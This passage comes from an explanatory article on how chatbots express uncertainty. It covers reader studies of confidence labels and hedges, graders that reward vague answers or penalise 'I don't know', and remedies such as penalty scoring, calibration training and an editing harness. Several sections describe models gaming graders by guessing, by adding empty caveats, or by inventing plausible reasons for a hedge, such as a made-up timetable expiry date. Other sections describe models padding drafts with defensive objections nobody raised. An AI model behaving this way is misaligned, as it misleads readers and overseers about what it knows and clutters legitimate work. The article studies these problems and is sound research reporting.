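These findings favor giving a number when the decision depends on how large the doubt is and someone has tested the model's figures. The wording should make clear what the number counts, as in "about one in five of my times for this line are wrong". An untested "85%" suggests precision the model may not have. In that case, a plain "I'm not sure" with a reason and a place to check is more honest and often more useful.

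### First impressions of a confidence label

Warren and colleagues then ran an experiment with 5,151 people. Each saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of the blood-pressure drug labetalol. Some answers were right and others wrong; the wrong starting dose, for instance, was five times the right one. Some people saw only the answer, while others also saw a confidence label, a percentage, a more prominent confidence bubble, source icons, or source icons with a sentence expressing high or low confidence.

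Among people who saw a confidence statement, those shown high confidence rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 on average, and those shown low confidence rated it at 3.62. Right answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, so stated confidence affected first impressions about as much as whether the answer was true.

The form of the indicator had little effect on trust. Confidence labels received the highest initial trust and percentages the lowest, even though most interviewees had preferred percentages. None of the indicators significantly changed trust compared with showing no indicator.

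The researchers then told participants whether the answer was right, and the differences between indicators disappeared. Trust rose by 0.45 points on average when the answer was right and fell by 1.42 when it was wrong. Stated confidence still had some influence, since trust fell further overall among people who had seen high confidence, though this may be partly because their trust started higher.

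Warren and colleagues suggest that cautious confidence indicators may be preferable, because a confident wrong answer damages trust more than a hesitant right one. That is a good reason to avoid overconfidence, but not to lower every confidence figure. The participants saw only one answer and had no decision to make, so the experiment couldn't measure the harm from needless checks.

High-confidence and low-confidence wording was also equally common on right and wrong answers, so an ideal reader would have ignored it. One low-confidence version warned that "there may be disagreement in the math world" about a simple calculation using Newton's second law. The experiment therefore shows how uninformative wording changes readers' impressions, but it does not show how much an informative hedge would help.

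Participants rated the medical answers less accurate (3.60) than the gardening answers (3.73) or the calculation (3.75). Warren and colleagues suggest that people consider the stakes as well as the indicator, and may rely more on intuition when there is a risk. In their survey, 79% thought it important to know when an AI lacks confidence about health, compared with 59% for everyday information.

The answers themselves could also explain the difference. A reader can follow the steps of a calculation but can't work out a drug dose from the text. The medical answers, right or wrong, also ended with advice to consult a healthcare professional, which the other answers didn't include. Warren and colleagues add that confidence indicators seemed less effective for medical questions, but the effect of high or low confidence on perceived accuracy didn't differ significantly between topics.

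### Trust, agreement and good decisions

Studies of hedging measure different outcomes. *U-Lens* (2026) lists research on trust, confidence, perceived accuracy, reliance, agreement, decisions and performance. Three of these are especially easy to confuse:

- Trust is the reader's attitude to the system.
- Agreement is whether the reader accepts a particular answer.
- Decision quality is how well the reader's final choice turns out, including the cost of any checking.

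A hedge can lower readers' trust in an answer without changing what they do. It can also make them agree with the AI less often and make worse decisions, if they reject correct answers instead of checking them.

In the best-known early experiment, *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...", participants had less confidence in the system and agreed with it less often. They also relied less on its wrong answers, which improved their decisions. Impersonal wording was less effective. Kim and colleagues concluded that developers should test such phrases with users before releasing a system widely. Microsoft's design guidance gives similar advice, recommending first-person hedges but warning that attempts to reduce overreliance can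 backfire.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people would rely on an answer introduced by different phrases:

| Phrase | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty certain it's" | 80% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

"Pretty sure" and "pretty certain" mean nearly the same thing, but they differ by 28 percentage points. The 4% is harder to interpret because it doesn't show what the other 96% would do. The hedge works well if they would check the answer, but if they would discard it, they may lose many right answers.

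A newer experiment, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), measured all three outcomes and found no improvement in decisions. Its 192 participants saw eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, four right and four wrong. They could follow links or search the web before deciding. One group saw no uncertainty information, and the others saw either one score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each reasoning step, or red shading on uncertain words.

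| Display | Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | Agreed with its answers | Participants' own answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.58 | 67.4% | 65.7% |
| One score | 3.50 | 65.7% | 61.7% |
| Score for each step | 3.44 | 66.9% | 64.6% |
| Shaded words | 3.62 | 73.0% | 64.8% |

The only significant difference from the group with no display was that people who saw shaded words agreed with both right and wrong answers more often, by about six percentage points. Since half the answers were wrong, the extra agreement did as much harm as good.

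The diagram reduced checking. People who saw it clicked a link for 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group without a display, and also searched the web less. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram seemed clear enough for people to judge the answer without looking elsewhere. Other detailed explanations of doubt could have the same effect, although the experiment didn't test hedge words. Models are often overconfident when wrong, as the researchers note, so more accurate scores might have helped.

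Records of real conversations suggest that hedges have only a small effect on how users respond. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed 368,644 exchanges in which a user replied to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. After an answer that expressed uncertainty, the ratio of users who asked for evidence or confirmation to users who accepted the answer was about 10% higher, and the ratio of users who disputed the answer to users who accepted it was 4% higher.

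These figures can't show whether the hedge caused the reaction, because uncertain answers may differ from others in other ways that prompt questions. The records also leave out checks made outside the chat, so a user who looks up the timetable and then continues without mentioning it is counted as having accepted the answer. Such checks may also take some effort, since only 1.3% of the answers contained a web address.

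### Running a small reader study

A company that wants to know whether its chatbot's hedges help can run its own experiment in five steps:

1. Take a random sample of the chatbot's answers and establish which are right. A sample with too many errors would encourage more checking than usual.
2. Make a copy of each hedged answer with only the hedge removed. Show one group of readers the originals and another group the copies.
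3. Let readers check any answer for a small cost, and make an unchecked error cost more. For train times, a check could take 2 cents off their bonus and a missed train 80 cents.
4. Record which answers they check, which times they choose and what they lose. Ask about trust separately.
5. At the end, ask how many out of 100 answers with the same wording they would expect to be wrong.

Suppose the rail company recruits 120 readers, 60 for each group, and gives each of them 20 answers from the timetable chatbot. Each group then sees 1,200 answers, of which 60 are wrong. The company might get these results:

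| | With hedges | Hedges removed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of doubtful answers checked | 60% | 30% |
| Share of other answers checked | 15% | 30% |
| Errors that readers missed | 28 of 60 | 42 of 60 |
| Average cost per question | 2.37 cents | 3.40 cents |
| Ideal reader's average cost | 1.04 cents | 2.00 cents |

"Doubtful" here means the answers that the chatbot originally hedged. The hedges save these readers 1.03 cents per question, slightly more than the 0.96 cents they would save an ideal reader, who checks every answer when there are no hedges. But with hedges, these readers still lose 1.33 cents more than an ideal reader would. Of that, 1.18 cents comes from not checking hedged answers, and the rest from checking plain answers unnecessarily.

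The last question in the procedure helps explain why readers don't check answers. If they expect only 2 in 100 hedged answers to be wrong, when 21 are, they have misunderstood the hedge, and stronger wording may help. If they expect 20 in 100 and still don't check, they understand the hedge but may find checking too much trouble or misjudge the consequences of an error. In that case, a direct link to the timetable may help more than changing the wording.

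The company should also ask readers whether they noticed the hedge, and show answers at their normal length and layout. A hedge that is obvious in a one-line answer may go unnoticed in a 40-line one. The task has to be hard enough to reveal mistakes, unlike the comprehension questions that all four readers of GPT-6-astra's revised papers answered correctly.

A study of this size can detect large effects, but 60 errors per group are too few to measure small ones. Each reader's 20 choices are also related, because some people check far more than others. The company should therefore calculate one average per reader before comparing the groups.

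### Do readers learn to skip hedges?

Readers may learn to ignore a blanket hedge. Computer security researchers have seen this happen with repeated warnings and call it habituation. *Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) cites that work as a reason to make warnings about AI specific to the exchange.

Elangovan and colleagues built a browser tool that uses a second AI model to look for problems in chatbot conversations, such as overconfidence and possibly invented facts, and shows a notice under each reply. In a two-week trial with 45 frequent chatbot users, nearly all said they had become more aware of possible harms, but this didn't necessarily lead to a noticeable change in behaviour. The users may have got used to the notices, or they may have had little reason to change. The study had no group that saw fewer warnings for comparison.

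*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), a high-school student's survey of 52 people, attributes the weak effect of AI disclaimers partly to habituation. Participants each read about ten short texts, some with a disclaimer, and rated the disclaimer's influence on their opinion from 1 to 5. The average was 3.26 when the disclaimer was at the top and 3.12 when there was none. People apparently reported being influenced by a disclaimer they hadn't seen, so the ratings are a poor measure of attention. The survey also didn't vary how often people saw disclaimers, so it can't show whether habituation weakened their effect. One participant said the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits and increased their confidence in the information, so a warning may also fail by raising trust.

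None of these studies varied how often a chatbot hedged and then measured whether readers overlooked an informative hedge, so there is no direct evidence that frequent hedges teach readers to skip all of them. Research on security warnings makes the idea plausible.

The reader study could add a stage to test whether seeing a hedge on every answer makes readers less likely to act on an informative one. One group would first read 40 answers with hedges only on the doubtful ones, and the other would read the same answers with a hedge on every one. Both groups would then read the same ten answers, including one with an informative hedge. If 60% of the first group and 40% of the second checked that answer, a study with about 100 readers per group would have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference.

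Lower checking in the second group might be reasonable, because those readers had good reason to think that this chatbot's hedges were uninformative. The researchers could therefore tell half of each group that a different chatbot wrote the last ten answers. If people who had seen constant hedging still ignored the new chatbot's hedge, they would be carrying over the habit without evidence that this chatbot's hedges were also uninformative.

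## Why models write empty hedges and what reduces them

A chatbot first learns from ordinary text. Developers then train it on answers graded by people or other models, so it writes more of whatever the graders favour. If the graders overlook empty sentences and mark down honest doubt, defensive vagueness can become more common without anyone intending it.

### Graders that favour vague answers

Preference models, which learn to predict which of two answers people prefer, do much of this grading. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such models overvalue five features of AI text, including vagueness. The paper defines a vague answer as one that makes many broad claims instead of explaining a few. In its example about exercise, the vague answer says that exercise helps with weight, supports health and enhances well-being. The specific answer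 says that exercise reduces fat around the organs, which lowers the risk of diabetes.

The researchers took 100 questions, most of them about research on language technology, and made a matched pair of answers to each:

1. GPT-4o answered the question.
2. It rewrote the answer as a broad overview that touched on many aspects without detail.
3. It rewrote the overview to be concrete, covering the most relevant aspect in depth at about the same length.

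They then compared the second text with the third. Both are rewrites, so any quirks that GPT-4o has when rewriting should affect both.

Three of the researchers judged every pair, and their majority view counted as the human preference. Four preference models disagreed with that preference on more than half of the pairs and chose the vague version about 61% of the time. Three chatbots acting as judges also favoured vague answers more than the researchers did.

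The researchers judged vagueness themselves because the questions required specialist knowledge, and used outside raters for the other four features. The researchers knew what they were testing, so their judgments are weaker evidence than those of the outside raters.

Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague statements may receive fewer penalties in the training data because they are harder to falsify. Someone comparing two answers can catch a wrong date much more easily than an error in a phrase like "enhances well-being". Their experiment didn't test this explanation.

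### Graders that punish doubt

Other graders penalise expressed uncertainty. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues (2025) examined ten popular tests of language models. Nine give "I don't know" no credit, the same as a wrong answer. The tenth uses a language model as the grader, and its instructions may lead it to score "I don't know" lower than a fair answer that contains invented facts.

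There is less evidence about preference models. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) says they inherit a bias from human raters, who often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, but it relies on an earlier paper for this claim.

The two findings are compatible because an answer can be vague without sounding doubtful:

| | Stated firmly | Hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | "The last train leaves at 22:40." | "The last train probably leaves at 22:40." |
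| Vague | "Trains run until late in the evening." | "Trains may run until late in the evening." |

A grader that penalises expressed doubt but overlooks vagueness will favour "Trains run until late in the evening". It will also favour the vague answer about exercise, which states every broad claim without qualification. A search for hedge words would find none in either answer.

Answer B, "22:40, but schedules may vary, so please check official sources", can score well for another reason. A grader that only compares the time with the timetable will mark it right and ignore the warning. The model therefore loses no marks for adding an empty caveat, but would get none for saying "I don't know". Some graders even reward caveats, as the AI reviewers of research papers did.

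These incentives help explain empty hedges, but they don't prove where any particular one came from. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested the graders, not chatbots trained with them.

### A penalty for wrong guesses

When a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0, guessing is always the better strategy, because even a 5% chance of being right is worth something. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target, *t*, in each question's instructions and scoring the answer accordingly:

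- right answer: 1
- "I don't know": 0
- wrong answer: −*t* ÷ (1 − *t*)

If an answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*). This is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*, so a model should answer only if its confidence exceeds the target *t*.

For *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 80% sure can expect 0.80 − 0.20 × 3 = 0.20 points and should answer. One that is 60% sure can expect 0.60 − 0.40 × 3 = −0.60 and should say that it doesn't know. (The September 2025 version of the paper gives the penalty as 2, but its formula gives 3. With a penalty of 2, answering would pay from 67% confidence.)

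| Chance of being right | No penalty | *t* = 0.5, penalty 1 | *t* = 0.75, penalty 3 | *t* = 0.9, penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |

The target can depend on how much the reader would lose from an error. It would be 97.5% for the traveller with 80 euros at stake, who should check any time that has more than a 2.5% chance of being wrong.

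Some exams, including older versions of the American SAT, have also taken marks off for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues add that the instructions must state the target, so that a model can adjust to it, and that the main tests in the field must adopt the rule. A separate test of honesty would have little influence if the tests that developers care about most still rewarded guessing.

The rule removes a reason to bluff, but it doesn't distinguish an informative hedge from an empty one. B and a bare "22:40" would still get the same mark. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that dividing answers into right, wrong and "I don't know" leaves out degrees of doubt.

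The rule can also encourage vagueness if the grader accepts coarse answers. In the earlier lighthouse example, the evidence gave a 65% chance for 1843, 95% for the 1840s and 99% for the nineteenth century. With a target of 75%, the expected scores for these answers would be −0.40, 0.80 and 0.96, so a model would score best by naming only the century. To prevent this, the grader would also have to reward precision, as Ellinger and Groh's scale does.

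### Teaching preference models to reject vagueness

Another remedy is to correct the preference models that grade answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs of answers, neither of them vague, from which people had chosen one and rejected the other. They had GPT-4o make the rejected answer vaguer, then trained the preference models further on 1,000 of these new pairs.

The preference models' disagreement with human judgments about vagueness fell by about 23 percentage points (95% interval 9 to 36). They also chose the vague version about 30 points less often. Their scores on a general test of preference models hardly changed.

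The improvement is large, but the training treats all vagueness as a fault. The pairs contain no case like Grice's "Somewhere in the South of France", where an imprecise answer is the most the speaker can honestly say. A preference model that learned to penalize every such answer would push chatbots back towards guessing. The researchers also didn't train a chatbot with the corrected models, so it is unclear how much less vague its answers would be.

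### Matching the hedge to the model's confidence

Other remedies change the chatbot itself. Most aim for faithful uncertainty, so that wording matches how consistently the model gives an answer. Eikema and colleagues did this by fine-tuning, which means further training on selected examples:

1. Ask the model each of 5,654 questions ten times.
2. Estimate its confidence in each reply from how many of the other nine don't contradict it.
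3. Rewrite the reply with the matching phrase from a fixed scale.
4. Train the model on the rewritten replies.

This method needs no answer key. For the open model OLMo 2 13B, the faithfulness score on PopQA rose from 0.52 to 0.78, compared with 0.58 when the researchers just asked the model to hedge. The new score is only slightly above 0.75, the most a blanket hedge can score. Accuracy fell by no more than 3.6 percentage points on any of three sets of questions.

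Faithful wording can also be unhelpful. The trained model called its own answer "impossible" or "almost impossible" in 54% of its PopQA replies, where "I don't know" would be shorter and clearer. The method also does not fix confident errors, as Eikema and colleagues acknowledge.

Changing the prompt takes less work than retraining the model. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) used one language model to write instructions for another. The most effective instructions describe the chatbot as very good at sensing its own uncertainty and give examples of hedges. They raised average faithfulness by up to 0.30 compared with no special prompt, and by up to 0.24 compared with a simple request to express doubt. Human judges preferred the answers produced with these instructions to those from the simple request 83% of the time.

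Much of the benefit came from the examples of hedges. On PopQA, GPT-4o mini scored 0.57 with the simple request, 0.68–0.69 with the examples but no mention of self-awareness, and 0.75 with both. The last score is still no higher than that of the best blanket hedge.

In June 2026 Liu, Caciularu and colleagues published a reinforcement learning method in which a model writes several answers to a question and gives each sentence a confidence number. Training rewards the model for matching these numbers to its confidence on repeated sampling, and for accuracy, calibration and correct format. The model also predicts how well its numbers will match. Among answers whose numbers match better than average, training gives extra weight to those where the model predicted the match accurately. A second language model then turns the numbers into hedges.

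The researchers compared all these approaches on ten sets of questions, using the revised faithfulness score:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, faithfulness | Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy | Qwen3-8B, faithfulness | Qwen3-8B, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 31% | 0.54 | 55% |
| MetaFaith prompt | 0.67 | 28% | 0.63 | 51% |
| Fine-tuned hedges | 0.66 | 31% | 0.67 | 38% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, numbers | 0.77 | 40% | 0.51 | 59% |
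| New method, numbers | 0.84 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |
| New method, numbers turned into hedges | 0.82 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |

The new method gave the best match and avoided the loss of accuracy that prompting caused in both models. It also worked on mathematics and other tasks, although its reinforcement learning used only PopQA questions. Ordinary reinforcement learning helped Llama but not Qwen, so rewarding faithful numbers isn't always enough. The comparison covers small open models and comes from the paper that introduced the new method.

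A developer who can't retrain the model is limited to prompts. For those who can, the reinforcement learning method is probably a better choice than fine-tuning the model to hedge, especially for Qwen, which lost 17 points of accuracy with that fine-tuning. None of these methods teaches a model to identify the cause of its doubt. That requires rewarding the model for giving correct reasons, as in Ren and colleagues' experiment.

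### Asking for hedges can make answers poorer

The MetaFaith prompts are instructions to match hedges to the model's confidence. Some companies, for legal reasons, instead tell models to use cautious language throughout. Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *One Token Away from Collapse*, tested one such instruction, which was to avoid definite claims and use words such as "may", "might" and "could".

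Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B each answered 40 questions with and without the instruction. GPT-4o compared the answers side by side and rated how thoroughly each covered its topic. With the instruction, the ratings fell by 26.4% for Llama and 26.8% for Qwen. GPT-4o chose the answer without the instruction in 95% of Llama's pairs and all of Qwen's.

The instruction didn't call for shorter or less detailed answers. An instruction to avoid commas, which has nothing to do with hedging, also reduced the ratings, by 31% for Llama and 71% for Qwen. The researchers think these models have learned to be thorough in one style, and plan a much poorer answer when an instruction disrupts it.

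Models can lose much less of an answer when they write it freely first and apply a restriction afterwards. When three models rewrote their finished answers without commas or without the word "the", they kept 59–96% of the original length. When they had to follow the ban from the start, their answers were 13–52% as long as the unrestricted ones. The researchers didn't test this for hedges, but it suggests writing the full answer first and adding caution afterwards.

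Part of the drop may reflect a bias against hedged prose in the judge, GPT-4o. Ten human raters confirmed that answers lost content when the models had to avoid certain words or punctuation, but they didn't rate the hedged answers. Both models are also small and old by now. Even so, a company that requires hedging should compare its chatbot's answers with and without the instruction side by side, because in the tests of banned words and punctuation on Llama, a judge that saw one answer at a time found a drop of only 3.5%, while direct comparison showed a drop of 23.4%.

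### Removing defensive statements from a draft

When a model has filled a text with caveats, an editor can tell it to stop. In *A Harness Reducing over-Defensive Writing in Agents by Isolating Objections*, Chang (2026) tested this instruction on 25 short drafts about business projects, which GPT-6.1 Sol had to expand into reports of about 500 words.

One draft sets a goal of cutting average processing time from 14 days to five. The model added that delivering the technology alone wouldn't show that the project had met its objectives, though nobody had claimed it would. Chang counts such denials as defensive, along with unsupported doubts, repeated limits, needless weakening of supported claims, and replies to objections nobody raised.

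When told to avoid defensive writing, the model replaced the denial with a positive statement that answered the same imaginary objection. It wrote that the assessment should cover operational improvements as well as completion of the technology.

Chang's alternative is a harness, a program that controls what each part of an AI system sees. It divides the work among three agents:

1. The reviewer reads the draft and lists the separate questions it raises.
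2. The filter estimates how likely a knowledgeable reader is to misunderstand or dispute each point. It passes on those above a threshold, normally 50%.
3. The writer sees the draft and the approved points, but not the rejected ones. It must not go beyond the evidence in the draft or weaken claims that the approved points don't concern.

The filter also picks out questions a reader might ask without disputing anything. The writer covers these in a final section on future work, which the user can delete.

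The separation matters because a writer that has seen an objection tends to answer it. In an earlier trial, Chang gave the writer every objection with its estimated probability and told it to ignore the unlikely ones, but an objection rated at 10% still appeared in the report.

| Method | Defensive statements | Unsupported facts | Claims kept from the drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 59 | 2 | 80% |
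| "Avoid defensive writing" | 7 | 51 | 78% |
| Harness | 2 | 0 | 93% |

The plain ban removed most of the defensive statements, but the reports now contained about two unsupported facts each, possibly because a writer discouraged from mentioning gaps fills them instead. Counting only caveats would miss this problem.

Chang told the writer in a single sentence that it need not consider any doubts or claims absent from the draft. This removed defensive statements about as well as the harness did. The reports then had one defensive statement and kept 96% of the claims. The harness works better when a draft needs some clarification, because it can let a useful question through.

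Chang tested a small sample, 25 drafts of one type, and used another language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, to count the statements and facts. The count also doesn't show whether a draft was right to omit a limitation. The students who checked models' additions to research papers found some justified, so a method that removes nearly every added doubt may remove some justified ones.

### Delete, specify, move or keep

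An editor can avoid these problems by finding out what lies behind each hedge before changing it. There are four possible edits:

- **Delete** the hedge if it gives no reason to doubt this claim and would be just as true of any similar answer.
- **Specify** it if there is a real doubt but the wording hides it. Name the affected claim, the cause and what the reader can do.
- **Move** it if it is useful but in the wrong place. A fact about the whole service belongs in one notice, and a doubt about one claim belongs beside that claim.
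- **Keep** it if it already passes the tests.

B contains two hedges, "schedules may vary" and "please check official sources". The right edit depends on what the editor finds:

| What the editor finds | Edit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The current timetable gives 22:40, and the traveller is going this Sunday, before it expires | Delete both | "22:40." |
| The timetable expires on 14 December, and the travel date is unknown | Specify both | "22:40 until 14 December. The operator's website will have the times after that." |
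| The only known risk is that one in 20 of the chatbot's train times is wrong | Move the warning to a notice | "22:40." The app's notice gives the error rate. |
| The chatbot adds this warning only on routes with engineering works | Keep the warning, and preferably specify it | "22:40, but engineering works may change this. Check the operator's list on the day." |

If the editor can't find out where 22:40 came from, the honest choices are to look up the time or say its source is unknown. Asking the model to "be more specific" is risky because it may make up an expiry date.

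For a longer answer, the editor should make these changes after the content is complete. The editor can then easily compare the two versions and check that no claim has disappeared or become stronger than its evidence.

### The style of a good hedge without the substance

Training could produce the same false precision on a much larger scale. If graders learn to prefer hedges with a cause and a clear instruction, a chatbot can earn their approval by attaching "under the timetable valid until 14 December" to every train time.

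Existing measures do little to prevent empty hedges. Faithfulness scores don't measure whether a stated reason is true. They also don't penalise repetition, as Liu, Caciularu and colleagues point out. This is one reason they trained the model to give numbers and left the choice of words to a second model. The second model receives the answer, a list of suitable hedges and notes on style or audience, but nothing about why the first model was unsure, so any cause it added would be a guess.

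Human raters can miss the problem too. People preferred the reworded hedges to those from fine-tuning in 95–98% of comparisons, but they judged variety, naturalness, helpfulness and suitability, and a fluent, invented reason could do well on all four.

Developers can discourage models from copying the style by checking the reason for a hedge as well as its wording. For train times, they could give the model timetables with different expiry dates, some well after the day of travel, and others with no date. The model should earn credit for mentioning an expiry date only when it matches the document and affects the journey. A model that had only learned to write "until 14 December" would then lose marks on most of the timetables.
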